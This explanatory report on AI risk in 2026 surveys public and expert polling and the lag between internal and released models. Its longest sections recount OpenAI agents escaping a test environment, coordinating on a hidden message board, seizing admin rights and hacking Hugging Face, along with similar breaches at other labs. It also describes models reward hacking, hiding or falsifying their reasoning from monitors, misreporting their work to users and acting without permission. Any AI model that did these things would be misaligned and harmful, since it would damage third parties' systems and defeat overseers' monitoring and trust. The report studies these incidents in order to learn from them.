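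None of these figures is an estimate of danger. A Nobel-level discovery by an AI might be a cure for a disease. Someone who expects very capable AI could be more frightened than the average person, or more hopeful.

### Who is more worried?

The public worries much more than AI experts do when pollsters ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center last compared the two groups in 2024, when it surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The survey also found that 51 percent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

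Pew found its experts through AI conferences, so they represent the wider field better than they represent the few companies trying to build superintelligence. They also answered before the events of 2026, and some may since have changed their minds. The public's views have changed little. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40 percent expected a negative one.

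Much of this worry is about jobs and dependence on AI rather than extinction. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, their most common fear was losing jobs, at 64 percent, followed by people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, at 56 percent. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Anthropic's staff may be at least as pessimistic about employment. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the staff expected AI to do far more of their work than the public did.

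Many Americans do fear extinction, though. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In everyday English, "likely" means well over 10 percent, so these voters' answers, taken literally, put the danger above the minimum that Hubinger gave in September, which made news around the world.

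The voters who called extinction likely may not have meant it so literally, because only 6 percent of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the whole sample called extinction likely but ranked other issues above it. Someone who believed extinction was likely in the way Coxon seems to would probably rank AI higher. Poll answers have no consequences for respondents, who may use them to express a general dislike of AI.

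Answers to questions about "concern" are even harder to compare with a probability. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. A person could be very concerned because they thought extinction was probable, or because they thought even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it was terrible. In a later YouGov poll, 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, as were 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. This poll comes closest to a like-for-like comparison on extinction, and it shows almost no difference. But the technology industry is so large that very few of these people can have worked on frontier models.

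In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the same as in 2022. The median was 10 percent among respondents whose version of the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. Since the median doubled with a change of wording, the answers were probably rough impressions rather than calculations. None of these pollsters asked frontier developers' staff and the public for the probability of extinction in the same words, so their results don't show which group would give the higher number.

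### Does working there make an estimate better?

If company staff gave a higher estimate of the danger than the public did, whether the public should defer to them would depend on how they arrived at their estimate.

Staff can see unreleased models, and some of their fears may come from what those models do. They can also see how fast the research is going and how colleagues behave under commercial pressure. This knowledge helps more in judging whether dangerous AI might arrive soon than in judging whether people could control a superintelligence, since nobody has seen one. Coxon's fear that the race will lead Anthropic to cut corners is a prediction about incentives that an outsider could make equally well.

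Many employees also held these views before they were hired. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to regard AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. If a company recruits people who are already afraid of AI, a survey of its staff will show high levels of fear whether or not its models are dangerous.

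The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" fit this explanation. According to a tally quoted by thezvi, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. All three companies build frontier models, so differences in what their staff have seen are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Recruitment seems a better explanation, although many of Anthropic's leaders also signed, which would have made it easier for their staff to do the same.

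Selection can also work in the opposite direction. People who think building superintelligence is indefensible may refuse to join these companies, or leave as Coxon did, so staff surveys may miss the most worried people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Asking the same people before and after they join would be a better test, but the only evidence of that kind comes from Buck's informal enquiries, which gave mixed answers.

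No one has a track record of forecasting extinction. As long as humanity survives, its survival is consistent with both a 10 percent forecast and a 0.1 percent forecast, and after an extinction no one would be left to check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to get around this in 2022 with a tournament. For months, AI experts debated the risks with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions. The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

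The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the tournament's short-range questions about AI, which weakens the case for preferring their number because of their record on other subjects. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Insiders have also expected progress too soon. In 2017, Sutskever expected robotics to be solved within three years. A good record on benchmarks would lend only modest support to an estimate of extinction, because someone who judges the pace of AI well could still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

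### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics such as Serazio and Marx suspect that talk of extinction helps sell AI by making it sound powerful. It may also distract from more ordinary harms. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, wrote that corporate filings should include the commercial account of AI's risks but not the tale of a runaway superintelligence. They wanted AI companies to report things like major outages, weakened safeguards and dependence on particular suppliers.

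About a year later, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Investors still valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, though the figure later fell closer to $1 trillion. The warning is equally weak evidence for sincere fear and for the critics' view that talk of doom is a sales pitch. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to include anything that might conceivably go wrong.

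Executives keep their shares and gain if investors are impressed. Their companies' support for "Pacing the Frontier" does little to dispel the suspicion of self-interest, because endorsing it required very little of them. The statement doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to slowing down, and the tools it calls for do not exist yet.

Coxon's warning cost him his Anthropic shares. He left after four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of the same recklessness. On the day Anthropic went public, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters at a protest demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. Other researchers,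 including several at Google, have also given up jobs over safety, though Axios presumes that their shares had already vested. Some signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter had left OpenAI before they signed.

Hubinger kept his job, but his reply was an unlikely way to advertise the company. Customers and investors might be impressed to hear that a company's product is dangerously powerful, but less so to hear that the company has no plan for controlling it, especially a few weeks before it files to sell shares. The 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously were not building a public reputation either.

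These sacrifices are good evidence that the speakers believe what they say, but not that they are right, since people have given up much more than shares for false beliefs. The warnings that reach the public are also a biased sample of opinion inside the companies. An engineer who sees the same models as Coxon and finds them unalarming has no reason to resign, and a post announcing a decision to stay would get far fewer than 115 million views.

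## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

Staff at AI companies, whether or not they find AI alarming, have usually worked with better models than anyone outside has. In 2026 the lead was probably a few months. A more exact estimate is hard because companies rarely say when a model first worked and never release some models.

### Why a model exists before its release

Training produces snapshots of a model that staff can run before training ends. The company then has to test the finished model, build safeguards and decide whether to sell it, but it can use the model for its own work throughout. Such use is called internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use the model. In early 2026, for instance, Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on the model that staff used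 it heavily for coding and generating data, while the general public had no access.

A company that benefits from a model in this way is under less pressure to sell it quickly. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an essay on which models outside safety researchers can use, ranks never releasing a model as the worst cause of the gap, followed by delaying its release. Even after release, the public version may refuse requests that staff can make, or cost outsiders too much to run at the scale that staff do. The essay predicts longer delays, mainly because governments will play a bigger part in release decisions.

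### From guesses to dates

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were not far ahead of what people could use for free. By Buck's account, however, OpenAI already had an early version of o1, which it did not release until September. Murati may well have been sincere, since an early version can be promising but not yet very useful.

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, guessed that companies typically announced a leading capability three to nine months after it first existed. Kokotajlo gave no data for the guess, but it fits GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and announced in March 2023. *Model access for third-parties* guessed in July 2026 that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. This second guess is about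 when people can use a model, which may be long after they hear of it.

By late 2026, the companies had disclosed enough to date a few cases. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available to staff on February 24, according to the model's system card. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, reported the release of a related model, Fable 5, on June 9. On August 7, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI was testing Astra internally, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates the release to September 3.

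| Model | First known internal use or testing | Announcement or first news of the tests | General release | Known lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | None under that name; Fable 5 on June 9 | 42 days to announcement, 105 to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 7 | August 7 | September 3 | At least 27 days to release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 28 | September 28 | None; OpenAI cancelled it | No release to measure |

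These lags are minimums, since Anthropic must have been training Mythos before February 24 and OpenAI was working on Astra well before August 7. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that became public in July. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, says only that staff had the model "weeks before launch".

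The 105-day figure for Mythos needs more caution. Fable 5 is an update of Mythos Preview, as *Behold Mythos!* explains, so the public never received quite the model that staff were using in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 also passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still could not test how well the new model could break into computers. A comment on *Model access for third-parties* says that Fable was up for only a day or so after its June release, and the essay itself says that in late June the public could not buy access to the strongest models.

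Three models from two companies are also not a fair sample. The table cannot include models that companies have never mentioned, and those may have the longest lags. The dates are compatible with a typical gap of three to six months between a model's existence and its release, but there are too few of them to establish one.

### A gap in ability as well as time

The forty-two days matter because Mythos Preview was a large jump in capability. Anthropic scored its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of those scores, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had previously gained about 15.7 points a year, so an eight-point gain would have taken roughly six months at that pace.

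Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, and its staff had an early version of Mythos nineteen days later. By then, customers using Anthropic's newest public model had one up to half a year behind Mythos in ability. The early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic scored, so the gap in February could have been smaller.

A fixed delay also matters more if progress speeds up. Suppose the best model at time *t* makes researchers *U*(*t*) times as productive, and outsiders always wait *d* months for it. The insiders' advantage is *U*(*t*) / *U*(*t* − *d*). This ratio stays the same if *U* grows by the same percentage every month, but it keeps rising if that percentage keeps rising.

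*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecast in which AI makes insiders' software research 84 times as fast by February 2029. Outsiders three months behind would work nine times as fast. By May of that year, the speedups would be 1,700 times for insiders and 84 times for outsiders, so the insiders' advantage would have grown from about nine times to about twenty. These numbers are speculative and, according to the essay, probably overstate the gap, because outsiders would do much of their work in areas where AI helps less. In November 2026, outside evaluators found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but by far less than in the forecast. According to the essay, successive models before Mythos were similar enough that waiting a few weeks for the best one hardly held outsiders back.

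### What the unreleased models have done

Mathematics provides the best public evidence of what these models can do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so they don't have to rely on the company's claims about the model's mathematical ability. But they can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed, or how the same model behaves when it controls a computer.

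Mills's report, which Axios published on November 24, was mainly about that kind of behaviour. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

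The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it passes a test. A more capable model is better at finding ways to earn the reward by cheating, including getting around safety restrictions. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking.

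Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, but they are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but weaker evidence that the models are uncontrollable, because outsiders have not seen the test results needed to judge that.

In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the stronger models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

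By then OpenAI had held back a model to its own disadvantage. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the confirmation came after The Wall Street Journal broke the news. The Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), describes a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

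OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and presented it as better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI's testers knew that the next model was worse in two important respects, while an outsider who followed the public models would probably have expected further improvement.

IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the decision concerned the planned release, and that neither the Journal nor The Washington Post gave a new date. A company that cancels a release can still use the model itself. However, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its development to be safe internally as well as when it shipped a model to users.

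### Out of reach and out of sight

There are good reasons to withhold some models. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Criminals could have used it too if Anthropic had sold it to the public, so the company at first gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive use. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially kept from the public altogether.

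Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does much less about a model that misbehaves while working for its developer, and it prevents most outsiders from looking for such behaviour. For the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the most capable model in its latest risk report was Opus 4.6. Readers of that report would have learned nothing about the stronger model that Anthropic's staff were already using.

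Kokotajlo feared that this would become normal as AI approached human ability, and that a few dozen people would end up judging whether the most powerful systems were trustworthy. He proposed that companies publish what their internal models can do and why they think those models are safe. He also wanted them to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models under heavy monitoring, while keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists. He conceded that this openness would help some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thought people exaggerated that drawback, since China's government would probably find out by spying anyway.

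Commercial pressure may keep the gap from growing too wide. When *Model access for third-parties* suggested that the Mythos generation might be the last that companies sold widely, a reader asked how they would increase their revenue without releasing better models. Another replied that they could keep improving smaller models for customers and reserve the largest for themselves. The essay's author put the chance of such a cut-off at perhaps 10 percent. OpenAI released Astra two months later, so it evidently still wanted to sell its best work. But by November, according to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Customers might then get products built with those models, but no direct access to them.

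Keeping models internal is less reassuring if companies don't guard them closely, and Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on September 29 that they often had not. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, October 2, 2026) reports his view that internal models have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not point to a specific one. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies.

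Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to measure everything a model can do, so a test without safeguards doesn't prove that staff use models without them in everyday work. OpenAI tightened its internal rules after the Hugging Face attack. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and went through a restricted period before it became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI first monitored Astra's actions for signs of misalignment inside the company, and later built its monitoring for customers on that internal system.

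Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic also held a 24-hour review, its first, to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. The model passed, but the review did not catch everything. In a system card passage quoted in Ninzaverse's *Anthropic built Claude Mythos and said no one is ready for it*, the company admits that it had not known how much risk some early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

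## What did companies know about dangerous model behaviour before outsiders did?

A company's staff have the first chance to notice dangerous behaviour in a model that only they can use, but they can miss it or fail to act. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a model OpenAI had never released. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier, but the company realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

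### Warning signs in May and June

Most of the public record of those weeks comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on August 26. The earliest trace dates from April 20, when an agent wrote a stray file to a shared system inside OpenAI's research network, and nobody seems to have noticed. On May 12 another agent used the same system to leave a note asking for a file that its task required. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had left the file out by accident. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the system into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents that were supposed to be offline had reached the internet.

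Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sighting OpenAI acknowledges. In the report, the company does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared system, causing an outage. On July 5 responders found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over the system. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

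Staff had now noticed the message board twice. But the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders handling the July 5 incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. They had found a compromised piece of software. They repaired it, told its maker about the flaw and let the tests continue.

### The victim knew first

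Agents were on the internet again by July 8. Many were stuck on ExploitGym tasks and went looking for the answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part, with weaker safeguards than the public version.

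Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data. On July 19 an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, where agents were still at work. Staff did not at first connect this activity with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had collected, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

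For four days, the victim knew more about the attack than OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. OpenAI could not have disclosed on July 16 what its staff had not yet worked out, but it could have disclosed the message board and the forbidden internet access, which some staff had known about since May.

On July 21, the day after linking the attack to its models, OpenAI (2026) admitted its part and attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The same update mentioned a "small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed login details on other services.

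### How long the public waited

On August 5, OpenAI described the message board and the earlier internet access in a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The late-May sighting and the June 27 decision came out three weeks later in the technical report. The table uses the dates in that report, along with Willison's summary of the talk.

| Date | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew | First public account | Delay |
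|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a stray file to a shared system | Apparently nothing | August 26 | 128 days |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of it, and the message board | August 5 for the behaviour, August 26 for the sighting | About 71 and 92 days |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff traced it to a test and let the test run | August 26 | 60 days |
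| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over the shared system | They opened a security incident | August 5 | 31 days |
| July 13 | The break-in at Hugging Face ends | Nothing | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's role | 3 and 8 days |
| July 20 | Staff connect their agents to the attack | They knew | July 21 | 1 day |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose the event that somebody else had already announced. It took between one and three months to disclose what only its own staff had seen. That comparison is a little unfair, because people often recognise a warning sign only after the disaster. Counting from July 20, when it had every reason to search its files, OpenAI took 37 days to disclose the May sighting, which is not very long for a large investigation.

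OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' hack of Hugging Face, and they published 91 pages. But the company asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May and June, and why they did not act.

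### Evidence nobody had read

OpenAI learned some of what it published in August only after the attack, when its researchers went back through millions of past training and test runs, including the reasoning the models had written out as they worked. They found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model behind the attack. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

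The agents had often written openly about what they were doing. During the attack, one wrote that it was targeting an outside company and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Anyone reading that at the time would have had good reason to shut the test down. OpenAI monitored such reasoning, but it focused on the coding agents its staff used and paid less attention to research runs.

OpenAI therefore knew in early July that agents had communicated without permission, reached the internet and taken over an internal system, although this knowledge was scattered among different staff. It also had evidence that cheating was increasing, but had not looked for it. Its logs contained a closer warning that on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents had used the exposed accounts of Hugging Face users to post material on that company's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between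 the two events, and its report does not suggest that anyone noticed the first one at the time.

A rule requiring companies to report what they know would have forced the company to disclose the June 27 alert. It would not have revealed the rise in cheating, because nobody had measured it. To find a change like that, someone has to require the company to look for it.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to research runs. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but it is easier to catch an attack after studying it for a month, and other agents might be less explicit.

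### Two employees had complained

On September 29 *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. In emails the reporters saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

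OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

If "months" means at least two, the emails date from mid-May or earlier, and the public learned of them at least four months later. The emails show that executives knew of a weakness in the company's monitoring, but not that they knew agents were already exploiting it. The employees may not have known either. OpenAI's own estimate of what better monitoring would have caught suggests that the two employees were right to complain.

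It is less clear whether the employees were complaining about the tests that went wrong. The executives wanted to release models on time, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack, and the warning may have been about that model or about the company's testing in general. The claim that nothing changed afterwards also rests on the employees' word. Marcus thinks the story is reason enough to replace OpenAI's management.

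At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, including some of those best placed to fill these gaps. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused the three of repeatedly breaking its rules on handling information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and said the company objected to how he communicated with METR. All three deny wrongdoing.

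### More incidents in September

OpenAI found more cases as its review continued. In July it had counted four outside accounts that its models had used in the Hugging Face attack and "a few" in other tests. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On September 25 it added that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services, and that it was removing users' images from sites where agents had posted them. In August OpenAI had written that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. Both statements can be true because the September finding came from a wider review, but a reader of the August report would not have expected that finding.

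Governments also learned that OpenAI's agents had accessed their websites. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that on June 18 an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. His government said the agent reached no personal information. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press chronology, places his announcement after OpenAI's July 21 statement, which means the delay was more than a month. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had compromised any. On the same day, Transluce, an AI research lab, said agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site.

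In another case, misaligned agents stored information and coordinated by writing pages on a German wiki. The wiki's volunteer administrator could see this activity before OpenAI had told anyone about it, and was already deleting the pages in June. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how one agent made a backup page with a name starting "ZZZ" because the deletions were going in alphabetical order.

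After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for evidence of similar behaviour and found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said the models had hacked into three organisations. Like OpenAI, it learned of the breaches afterwards, by investigating.

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, Meta said one of its models had got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked, which was after OpenAI's July statement and so at least seven weeks after the hacks.

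These cases are less independent than they look, because the security start-up Irregular was running the tests for both Google and Meta. Its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed. A shared fault can explain how models from different companies got out, but not why they then broke into other people's systems, which is more worrying.

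### Tens of thousands of incidents

On September 26 Axios reported that top AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) added the next day that some involved government sites. Other figures published that week suggest that few of the incidents were as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, and according to 杨's summary, the Times counted more than ten notable episodes at OpenAI in which its systems had tried to break into organisations, invented data or covered up mistakes.

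The companies were still investigating these cases, and "incident" is a broad word. OpenAI's categories range from getting past another company's access controls to "agent spam" (posting unwanted material on someone else's site).

Companies also run their models so often that even rare misbehaviour produces a large count. Take some invented figures. A company reviews 500,000 runs and finds that in 2 percent of them the agent did something it was not supposed to do:

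500,000 × 0.02 = 10,000 cases

If one in 200 of those cases affected somebody else's system, the company would have 50 serious cases. Three companies of this size would have 150 serious cases out of a total of 30,000.

Tests tend to raise the rate of dangerous behaviour. In a cybersecurity test, the model is told to break into something, often with its safeguards off, and some tasks may be impossible. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When its researchers repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, sometimes by a hundredfold or more. A hundredfold fall would cut the 10,000 invented cases to 100.

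This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, but customers run these models far more often than testers do, so even a very low rate could produce many cases. The total is also a poor measure of the danger, because it counts an unwanted wiki page and a break-in at another company as one incident each. Outsiders would learn more from a count of incidents at each level of severity, along with the number of runs each company had checked.

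### Did the companies disclose enough?

OpenAI volunteered a good deal of information. It named itself a day after finding the connection and published a decision, on June 27, that makes its staff look careless and that outsiders could not have discovered. It also let METR and Redwood publish their own findings. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover an unreleased model, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to do much of this. In July, the LessWrong post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* had praised the company for a candid account of problems with a misaligned internal model, which OpenAI had taken offline while it built new safeguards.

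Several disclosures look less generous given the circumstances. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Google confirmed its hacks after a newspaper asked about them, and OpenAI explained the wiki episode after a news report had exposed it. Two days before the technical report came out, news broke that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). OpenAI deserves most credit for revealing the May sighting and the June decision, which nobody outside had found, although these were among the facts it took longest to publish.

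The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's shorter account does quote the agents at length, but the lack of employees' reasoning is the more important omission. Readers can learn what an agent wrote before it attacked Hugging Face, but not why the on-call staff thought on June 27 that the test could safely continue, or what the team that saw the message board in May did next. OpenAI concedes only that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

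The delays also arose because OpenAI had no rule for disclosing such cases. In a statement about the wiki, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure, but had treated misalignment mostly as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards. OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for when and how to share misalignment incidents, and promised a framework soon. Until then, staff who saw an agent ignore its restrictions had no deadline for telling anyone outside the company.

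## What did outside evaluators find when companies let them in?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. OpenAI asked METR to study only one week of its agents' behaviour. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 5, 2026, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, mostly because of AI. The private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August, which METR also read, was less reassuring than the public one.

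### Eleven weeks of access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its evaluation of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data. Mowshowitz's thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

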